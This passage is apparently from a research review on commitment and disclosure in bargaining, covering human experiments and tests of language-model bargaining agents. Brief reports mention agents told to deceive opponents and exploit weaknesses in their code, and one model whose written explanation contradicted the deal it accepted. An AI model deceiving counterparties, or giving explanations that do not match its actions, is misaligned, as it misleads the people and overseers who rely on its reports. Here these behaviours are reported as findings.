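His remedy is a rule that first explores in a way that doesn't depend on the buyer's valuation, then learns as usual while checking whether the seller's terms still fit the earlier pattern. If the terms change in a way that suggests the seller is adapting to the buyer, the rule stops buying for good. The seller knows this in advance, so to keep her as a customer he has to behave as if he had committed to a stable policy before he learned her valuation. In the long run, she gets at least as much as she would from the offer that is best for a seller who knows only how valuations are distributed.

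A seller's learning rule can also hurt him. In the model of *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024), a no-regret seller uses what buyers reveal to charge them different prices in most rounds where they behave truthfully. As a result, he earns less in the long run than he could by limiting this price discrimination.

### Bidding against a seller who learns

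The learning buyers lost money because their next move depended on past payoffs, which the seller controlled. A public learning rule lets the other side lead in this way, whereas someone with a public fixed rule can become the leader. The roles are reversed when a seller sets reserve prices from past bids, as many do in online advertising. *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) treats the bidder as the Stackelberg leader and the seller as the follower.

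In the main auction, the highest bidder wins if her bid meets her personal reserve price, and she pays the higher of that reserve and the second-highest bid. The seller treats her past bids as her valuations and sets the reserve that would earn the most if she were the only bidder. If her valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and she bids truthfully, her reserve is 0.5.

Suppose instead that she bids truthfully only when her valuation *v* is at least 0.5, and otherwise bids 0.25/(1 − *v*). She then bids 0.25 when the item is worth nothing to her and 0.42 when it is worth 0.4. For any reserve *r* between 0.25 and 0.5, the share of her bids that reach *r* is 0.25/*r*, so every reserve in that range appears to earn the seller 0.25. A tiny change to her rule makes the lowest of these reserves strictly better for him, so he lowers her reserve to 0.25.

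She sometimes pays more than the item is worth to her, but she also wins many items that she could not have won under the old reserve. The table gives her average gain per auction against one truthful rival with the same spread of valuations.

| Her bidding rule | Her reserve | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| Always 70 percent of her valuation | 0.35 | 0.102 |
| Overbids on valuations below 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.132 |
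| Overbids on valuations below 0.2, underbids on those from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.147 |

Overbidding on valuations below 0.5 raises her gain by 57 percent without costing the seller or the rival anything. Her overpayments make up for the lower reserve, and her extra gain comes from sales that would not have happened otherwise. Under the last rule, she bids about 0.16/(1 − *v*) on valuations below 0.8 and truthfully on higher ones. This raises her gain by 76 percent, but she has to know how her rival bids, and the seller's revenue from her falls by about 30 percent.

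If every bidder uses a rule of this type, there is an equilibrium in which they earn as much as they would with no reserve. With two bidders, each earns 0.167, twice what each earns from truthful bidding.

Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, trained a small neural network to find such rules for other auctions and another distribution of valuations. In the same type of auction, the strategic bidder gained 50 percent more than she would have by bidding truthfully when she faced one rival, 29 percent more with two rivals and 14 percent more with three. In a Myerson auction, where the seller also uses the bid data to decide who wins, the improvements were 113, 87 and 67 percent. These figures come from simulations in which the rivals bid truthfully and the seller knows the exact distribution of the strategic bidder's bids but treats them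 as truthful.

A seller can protect himself by basing each bidder's reserve on her rivals' bids instead of her own, so she can't lower it by changing her bids. This works only if she has rivals with similar valuations. If one advertiser values the space far more than everyone else does, a reserve based on her rivals' bids will be much too low.

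## Do people concede to a policy they can see?

In theory, a proposer who sees a binding minimum of 99 dollars offers 99. *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2006) tested whether real proposers do this. Each responder set a minimum acceptable offer, and each proposer could look at it for free before making his offer. The responder set her minimum while the proposer was deciding whether to look, according to an earlier version of the study, *Can Information Backfire?* (Poulsen and Tan, 2004).

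If both care only about money, she should demand nearly all of it, and he should look at her demand and give in. The free information should therefore cost him most of the money.

As the experiment went on, more proposers looked at the responder's minimum, and more of them used it to earn as much as possible. But most of those who looked offered exactly her minimum if it was half or less, and let the deal fail if it was more. With 100 dollars to divide, a proposer who sees a minimum of 60 and refuses to meet it gives up 40 dollars.

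A substantial share of proposers never looked. Not looking gave them no strategic advantage, because the responder didn't know whether they had looked. The chance to look lowered proposers' average earnings and raised responders', but both by less than theory predicts.

### Responders who bind themselves

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in whole euros. The students played 16 rounds, each with a new partner. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version of the game, the proposer couldn't see the responder's threshold. In another, the proposer saw the threshold before making an offer, and the responder could not go below it.

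Since the proposer gets 2 euros without a deal, the responder's best commitment is 10 euros, but no responder chose it. The most common commitment was 6, an equal split, and Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average at about 6.4. Proposers in the version with hidden thresholds, who had the same kind of advantage, were greedier. Seven of them tried to keep 10 euros or more, 39 times in all.

The table gives estimated average earnings in the last round.

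| | Hidden threshold | Published, binding threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Responder | €3.63 | €5.94 |
| Proposer | €5.91 | €5.73 |

Publishing a binding threshold raised responders' earnings by more than 2 euros. Proposers earned 18 cents less, a difference that is not statistically significant. Responders gained because fewer deals failed. By the last round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than when thresholds were hidden.

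People learned this gradually. When thresholds were published, the agreement rate rose by about one percentage point a round. About a fifth of responders kept asking for more than half, and some proposers learned to give in to them.

In a third version, both players could commit at the same time. A proposer gains nothing by committing, because he could instead wait, see what the responder has demanded and keep the rest. Proposers committed anyway, and by the end nearly everyone on both sides was asking for 5 or 6 euros.

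Chlaß and Miettinen doubt that a dislike of unequal payoffs can explain the responders' restraint by itself, since proposers in the ordinary game were willing to ask for more. They suggest that people also react to how much choice the other side leaves them. A responder who commits to a minimum of 6 euros still lets the proposer choose an equal split. If she commits to 8, he can't, and he may retaliate by letting the deal fail. Students who behaved this way gave answers to a questionnaire on moral reasoning that fit this explanation. Because so few responders demanded much more than half, the experiment is weak evidence about how proposers would treat a threshold of 9 or 10.

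Some responders also choose not to make a demand binding when they can. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders chose both a minimum demand and the penalty for accepting less. Fewer than 40 percent chose a penalty high enough to make the demand fully credible, although proposers tended to offer more to those who did.

Chen and colleagues tested whether responders choose a low penalty so that they can still back down if the proposer also has a minimum he won't go below. They told some responders the proposer's minimum in advance, and the results suggest that this was not why responders chose low penalties.

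### Sending someone else to bargain

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied ultimatum games in which one player sent a delegate. When the other side could see how the delegate would be paid, delegation helped whichever player used it. The responder's gain fits Schelling's account of commitment.

Proposers also gained, which is harder to explain because a proposer already moves first and doesn't need a delegate to commit himself. His share rose whether he had to use a delegate or chose to. One possible reason is that a third person makes the game feel more competitive, so players care less about fairness.

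When the proposer couldn't see the contract, the responder's share fell. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute this to proposers' belief that a delegate would be more willing than the responder herself to accept a tough offer. Proposers were therefore responding to the presence of a delegate, and a responder who couldn't show her contract would have done better to bargain for herself.

### Conceding to an unequal split

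In some experiments, people concede to a leader who takes much more than half. In Huck and Müller's test of noisy observation, a follower who matched a leader's choice of S earned half as much as the leader. Refusing by choosing C cost the follower 1.60 marks and the leader 3.20.

When followers could see the leader's move perfectly, they refused in only 8 of 77 cases, and one student made half of those refusals. When the signal was sometimes wrong, followers who read S refused in 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5 percent. They mostly acted as if the signal were correct, which made it worthwhile for leaders to commit.

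Huck and Müller also ran a longer session with 22 more students, in which the signal was wrong 10 percent of the time. Only 3 of the 11 leaders chose S in the first round, but 9 did so in each of the last three rounds. The other two leaders nearly always chose C, which they considered less risky.

Followers may have been so compliant because the game offered no equal split. Huck and Müller chose the payoffs this way to keep fairness from being a main influence on play. If both players chose C, the follower got more than the leader, so the leader could see that outcome as unfair too. In other experiments, where two firms could choose from a wide range of quantities, followers often punished a leader who took full advantage of moving first. Those leaders would have earned more by producing less than the theoretically optimal quantity.

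### Where people stop conceding

If an equal split is possible, people usually concede to a visible commitment that demands up to about half. When it demands more, some refuse even though refusing leaves them with less, and more do so as the demand rises. At the refusal rates in Poulsen and Roos's demand game, described earlier, a demand of 65 points earns an average of 51 and a demand of 80 earns 24. A player who can count on 50 by asking for half gains only about 1 point on average by asking for 65, and loses about 26 by asking for 80.

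Refusing cost little in these experiments. A proposer in Jena who refused to meet a threshold of 8 euros got 2 euros instead of the 4 he would have kept by agreeing. Refusing to meet a threshold of 10 would have cost him nothing. Huck and Müller's students earned about 25 marks each for roughly an hour's work. Someone who will give up 2 euros to punish a greedy stranger may not give up 20,000, so people might concede more when more is at stake, though these experiments can't show how much more.

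The participants were also mostly students who dealt anonymously with strangers. A company's purchasing manager has to answer to someone else for the deals she turns down, which could make her less willing to give up money by refusing one. But she may also expect to deal with the same supplier again, and refusing now could get her better terms later.

### When people know what is at stake

Fairness can limit a demand only if people can tell how unequal it is. In a 1982 experiment, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had pairs of players divide lottery tickets. Each player's tickets gave him a chance to win his own prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. The two tended to divide the tickets about equally when the player with the $5 prize knew only his own prize, but when he knew both, he often held out for more than half to make up for his smaller prize.

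Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, studied the same question with take-it-or-leave-it offers. They assigned 374 people at two American universities to be buyers or sellers for 30 rounds. In each round, the good was worth 70 or 90 points to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30. The buyer proposed a price, and the seller accepted or refused. The researchers paid participants 50 cents per point for one round picked at random.

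Each buyer and seller knew their own figure. Depending on the version, the buyer, the seller, both or neither also knew the other side's figure. Huang and colleagues measured inequality as the buyer's share of the gains minus the seller's, counting it as zero if the deal failed or the seller got more. The table shows averages for the last ten rounds.

| Who knows the other side's figure | Inequality, in percentage points |
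|---|---|
| Both | 10.2 |
| Only one of them | about 20 |
| Neither | 25.0 |

Information affected how people divided the gains, but the share of successful deals was about the same in every version.

One reason is that buyers with a high valuation could pass for buyers with a low one. Suppose the seller's cost is 10. If the buyer values the good at 70, a price of 40 splits the gains equally, 30 each. If she values it at 90, the same price gives her 50 and the seller 30. A seller who doesn't know her valuation can't tell the two cases apart. Buyers with high valuations made lower offers when sellers didn't know their valuations, and sellers accepted those offers.

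Sellers also cared about what the buyer knew. Those with high costs were more willing to accept a bad deal, such as a price of 40 when their cost was 30, if the buyer couldn't tell how bad it was for them. *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency* (Gehrig, Güth and Levinsky, 2003) suggests a similar concern. Players in this experiment didn't know at first what each side would get without a deal, and responders accepted more offers when they could see whether the proposer had acquired this information.

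These results differ from the theory of revealed valuations. If sellers cared only about money, a buyer who didn't know the seller's cost would do best to offer 30, which every seller would accept. If she knew the cost, she could offer 10 when it was low. Knowing the cost would therefore earn her an average of 10 more points, or 5 dollars. In the experiment, buyers never gained from knowing the cost, and knowing it hurt them if the seller also knew their valuation. But sellers earned more when they knew the buyer's valuation.

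### Facing a fixed extortionate strategy

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that reward the other player for cooperating but take most of the gain. For *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski programmed computers to use such strategies and had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds against them.

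*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which later reanalysed the data, gives the payoffs. Each player earned 30 cents a round if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other player earned nothing.

The most extortionate program worked as follows:

- It defected in the first round, and in every round after one in which the student had defected.
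- If both had cooperated in the previous round, it cooperated 69 percent of the time.
- If only the student had cooperated, it cooperated 54 percent of the time.

Against this program, a student who always cooperates earns about 19 cents a round, the most he can earn in the long run, and the program earns 37. Whatever he does, the program earns on average about 3 cents above the 10-cent level for every cent he earns above it.

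Hilbe and colleagues compared extortionate programs with generous ones, which also rewarded cooperation but never earned more than the student on average.

| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation in the first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Students' cooperation in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students who always cooperated in the last ten rounds | under 14% | over 63% |
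| Students who never cooperated in the last ten rounds | a third | 1 in 30 |

Fewer than one student in seven gave in completely to extortion, and a third refused to cooperate at all by the end. The most extortionate program earned 19 cents a round, and the students who faced it earned about 13. If the students had cooperated fully, the program would have earned 37 cents and the students 19. The most generous program earned 24 cents, more than the extortionate one. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that each 10-point drop in a student's cooperation rate cost the extortionate program 2.9 cents a round and the student 1.1.

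They interpret this as punishment, and more than half the students said equality had affected their decisions. But students also tended to copy the program, cooperating 81 percent of the time after it had cooperated and 22 percent after it had defected. Since an extortionate program often defects, copying it would lower students' cooperation even if they didn't mean to punish it.

The students couldn't read the program's strategy, and nobody told them they were playing a computer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They told some students that the opponent was a computer, and let some play 500 rounds instead of 60.

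Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew they faced a computer and played 500 rounds. Under those conditions, extortion averaged 2.94 points a round and generosity 2.26. In the last 60 rounds, extortion averaged 3.13, more than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation was worth in this version. When students knew they faced a computer but played only 60 rounds, the two programs scored about the same. When students didn't know, generosity earned more, and its lead was larger in 500 rounds than in 60.

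In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people also tried to extort one another, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

An outside reward can make a human extortioner less likely to back down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a 10-euro bonus for outdoing their partners. Those who behaved like extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them. They earned less from the game than generous players did and came out ahead only because of the bonus. Like the bet in Schelling's house example, the bonus gave them a reason to hold firm, but many of their partners still refused to give in.

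Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine. Alternatively, students who knew they faced a computer may have realised sooner that punishing it would not change its behaviour. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no student faced a human opponent known to follow a fixed rule. If the second explanation is right, a person who could prove that her strategy was fixed might win the same concessions as the program.

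## How do AI bargaining agents respond to disclosure?

People often reject a very unequal split even when refusing costs them money, but some AI agents accept one when both sides know how much there is to divide. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by varying only what agents knew about each other's valuations. The agents ran on ten language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and mostly dealt with copies of the same model. They bargained over a single good, bid in auctions and swapped resources.

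### Bargaining over one good

In the bargaining game, the seller's agent knows what the good costs it and the buyer's agent knows what the good is worth to it. They take turns to name a price, accept the other's last price or walk away. The researchers chose 15 pairs of costs and valuations at which both sides could gain from a deal. They ran each pair with the seller opening and with the buyer opening, and allowed two, four or six messages. The last message can only accept or refuse. Agents received one of three levels of information:

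- least: their own figure, and the fact that costs and valuations each range evenly from 20 to 100
- coarse: the same, plus an assurance that some price would benefit both sides
- full: both exact figures

With two messages, this is an ultimatum game. In theory, the assurance does not change the opening price. A seller with a cost of 40 does best to ask for 70 with or without it, because the assurance rules out only buyers who would have refused 70 anyway. If the seller knows the buyer's valuation, it should ask for just under that amount.

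GPT-5.1 came close to this prediction. The table shows the seller's average share of the gains in the deals that two of the models reached.

| Model, messages and information | Seller opens | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages, coarse | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages, full | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages, full | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages, full | 98.7% | 17.4% |

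In two-message deals with full information, GPT-5.1 buyers settled for about 3 percent of the gains when the seller opened, and GPT-5.1 sellers settled for less than 1 percent when the buyer opened. Human responders usually refuse such offers. The agents may have been more willing to accept because they were prompted to maximise their own payoff and told that fairness and equality earned nothing extra. Each figure in the table comes from at most 15 negotiations, and the models ran at a low reasoning setting.

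The side that opens keeps an advantage in longer games because it also makes the last offer. In a six-message game, it can name a price in the first, third and fifth messages, and the other side must accept or refuse in the sixth.

Erdogan and colleagues score each division as four times the product of the two sides' shares of the gains. An equal split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and no deal scores 0. When Grok 4.7 had six messages, its agreement rate rose from 80 percent with coarse information to 100 percent with full information. But the average score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, roughly that of a 95–5 split. The most equal offer in each negotiation scored 0.97 on average, so one of the agents had usually proposed a nearly equal division before they agreed to a very unequal one.

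Other models divided the gains more equally when they could exchange more messages. With full information, Claude Opus 5.5's deals scored 0.24 on average with two messages and 0.92 with six. A score of 0.92 is close to that of an equal split, though a 64–36 split would also earn it. GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.06 to 0.83. At six messages, full information raised the overall score, which counts failed negotiations as zero, for seven of the ten models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

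GPT-5.1 seems to have used its last offer more aggressively when it knew the other side's figure. With full information, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached a final offer, and the opener raised its demand in 13 of those. With coarse information, only five reached a final offer, and the opener raised its demand in two. Huang and colleagues found that people's divisions were most equal when both sides knew both figures, the opposite of the pattern for GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

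Full information helps most when the gains from trade are small. If the seller's cost is 60 and the buyer's valuation is 65, agents that have to guess can easily miss the narrow range of prices acceptable to both. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another. When the gains were 15 or less, full information raised the average score of every pairing, by between 8 and 78 points out of 100. When the gains were above 35, it lowered the score of every pairing that included GPT-5.1, by 13 to 28 points.

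### When only one side knows

In another version, the researchers gave the exact figures to only one agent and didn't tell the other. When the seller opened a two-message game, informing only the seller raised its average gain for all ten models, compared with coarse information. When the buyer opened, doing so left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten. The seller could then only accept or refuse, which requires knowing its own cost but not the buyer's valuation. In longer games, the effect varied more from model to model.

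This comparison changes two things at once, because the uninformed agent also lost the assurance that a deal was possible. It also didn't know that the other side had seen its figure, so it had no reason to protect itself.

An agent that can make offers may still fail to use what it knows. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that bargained over several terms at once. Agents that were given the other side's preferences described them accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers affected the outcome more than this information did. An agent bargaining over a single price can profit from such information just by asking for more, but these agents would have had to trade concessions on some terms for gains on others.

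### Auctions in which both sides ask for too much

In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without seeing anyone else's. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, until the auction reaches a pair whose bid is below the asking price and stops. Agents with coarse information know how the buyers' valuations rank and how the sellers' costs rank, while agents with full information know the exact figures.

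Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 dollars and it costs the seller 40. If the buyer bids 70 and the seller asks for 50, they trade at 60. But a buyer that knows the seller's cost may bid only 50, and a seller that knows the buyer's valuation may ask for 70. Each then demands 30 of the 40 dollars they could gain together, so they don't trade, just as incompatible demands prevent a deal in the Nash demand game.

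The next table shows how much of the possible gains the agents achieved.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full information lowered the gains for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. With every model, sellers set their asking prices further above their costs, and with nine of the ten, buyers bid further below their valuations. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and the agents would have achieved more than 99 percent of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded.

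Opus 5.5 shared the gains fairly equally in six-message bargaining but lost a third of them in the auction. One likely reason is that agents could lower excessive demands while bargaining but had only one chance in the auction.

The researchers also ran a smaller set of auctions in which they gave exact figures to only the buyers or only the sellers, and this time they told everyone they had done so. The side with the exact figures got a larger share of the gains with all four models tested.

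### Swapping resources

Exact valuations can also help agents find a better deal. Suppose agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. Agent B has one unit of X and two of Y, and values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If A trades its two X for B's two Y, A gains 20 and B gains 180, for a total of 200, the largest possible. But if A knows B's valuations, it may offer only one X for the two Y. A then gains 65 and B gains 85, so the total falls to 150.

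GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7 percent of the possible gains when each agent knew only which resource the other preferred, but 90.8 percent when each knew the other's exact valuations. With the exact valuations, it made more counteroffers that raised its own gain but lowered the total. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72.1 percent to 85.6 percent with the same information because it proposed better swaps. When there were ten resources instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and knowing the exact valuations raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

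In a separate test with four models, a third copy of the same model acted as a mediator and was told to maximise the total gain. It proposed a swap that both agents could accept or refuse. Total gains came close to the maximum when the mediator knew the exact valuations.

### Knowing a valuation without knowing the policy

All these experiments disclosed valuations rather than policies, and none of the bargaining agents could commit to a minimum. In the auctions, each price was final, but nobody saw it in time to respond. The results therefore suggest what an owner might lose if her agent's instructions revealed her valuation, but not what she might gain by publishing a tough rule.

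Researchers could test the effect of making a bargaining policy public by giving the responder a fixed minimum acceptable offer and showing it to the proposer in only some of the games, as Chlaß and Miettinen did with students. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with language-model bargainers.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) varies how much players can learn about each other's programs. When players could learn more, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and more emerged when successful programs spread. But the players were formal programs in a prisoner's dilemma, not language models dividing money. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that even signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate.

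### Reading the other side's code

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, agents running on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play for them in either a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. Before writing a new program, an agent could read the one its opponent had just used, and the programs could also read each other as they played. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive the opponent where it helped.

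After the first program, about 90 percent of the agents' new programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one. Agents told to deceive tried most often to exploit a weakness, while cooperative agents mostly added defences. Cooperative agents earned less against the other two types, but the exploitation was moderate. The counts depend on how another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. The code was visible in every game, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading it from the effect of watching earlier rounds.

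Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested how well models understand such code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code. Models made more mistakes about programs that randomise. Newer models may do better, but disclosing a tough rule can't win concessions from a reader who misunderstands it.

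An agent's explanation of its decision can be a worse guide to its behavior than its code. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining game, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making deal in 13 of 270 negotiations, and in 11 of those 13 cases, it wrote in its explanation that it should refuse. One buyer with a valuation of 41.40 accepted a price of 55, then calculated in its explanation that it would lose 13.60 and should refuse. A safeguard blocked the deal. The required format put the decision before the explanation, so the model may have chosen before doing the arithmetic.

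### Reading a written strategy

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) used strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the recipient or keeps them all, and the recipient can't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The table shows three of them.

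| Strategy | How many of the nine shared with it | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Share with anyone who would share with it | 8 | 59.1 |
| Always share | 5 | 48.1 |
| Always take | 1 | 40.4 |

Four strategies took everything from a strategy that always shares. One of the four takes from everyone, but the other three did so because of the policy the generous strategy disclosed. For example, one of them shares only with players whose decisions depend on whom they are facing, and the generous strategy's decision does not.

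Publishing a tough rule didn't help either. Only the strategy that always shares gave anything to the one that always takes. A recipient here can't reject the split, as a responder in the ultimatum game can, so a dictator loses nothing by ignoring its demands.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 reached the same decision as Opus 4.6 in at least 96 percent of cases when they applied the same strategies. But the models were following assigned rules, so the tournament doesn't show how they would respond to a public rule if they could choose for themselves.

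### Binding agreements and threats

In some experiments, language models help choose the rules that bind them. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, found that agents could cooperate more successfully when they negotiated enforceable contracts than when they could only trade. In *CoopEval* (2026), agents propose and vote on mediators whose full plan everyone knows in advance. By contrast, a proposer who faces a published threshold has no say in setting it.

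An agent's response to a credible demand may also come from its instructions. One prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tells an agent to ignore empty or harmless threats, but to give in when a threat is likely enough to be carried out and resisting would leave its user far worse off than conceding. Because the agent was told to give in, its doing so is not evidence of how it would respond without the instruction. If such a prompt became public, anyone who read it would know what kind of threat the agent is told to give in to.
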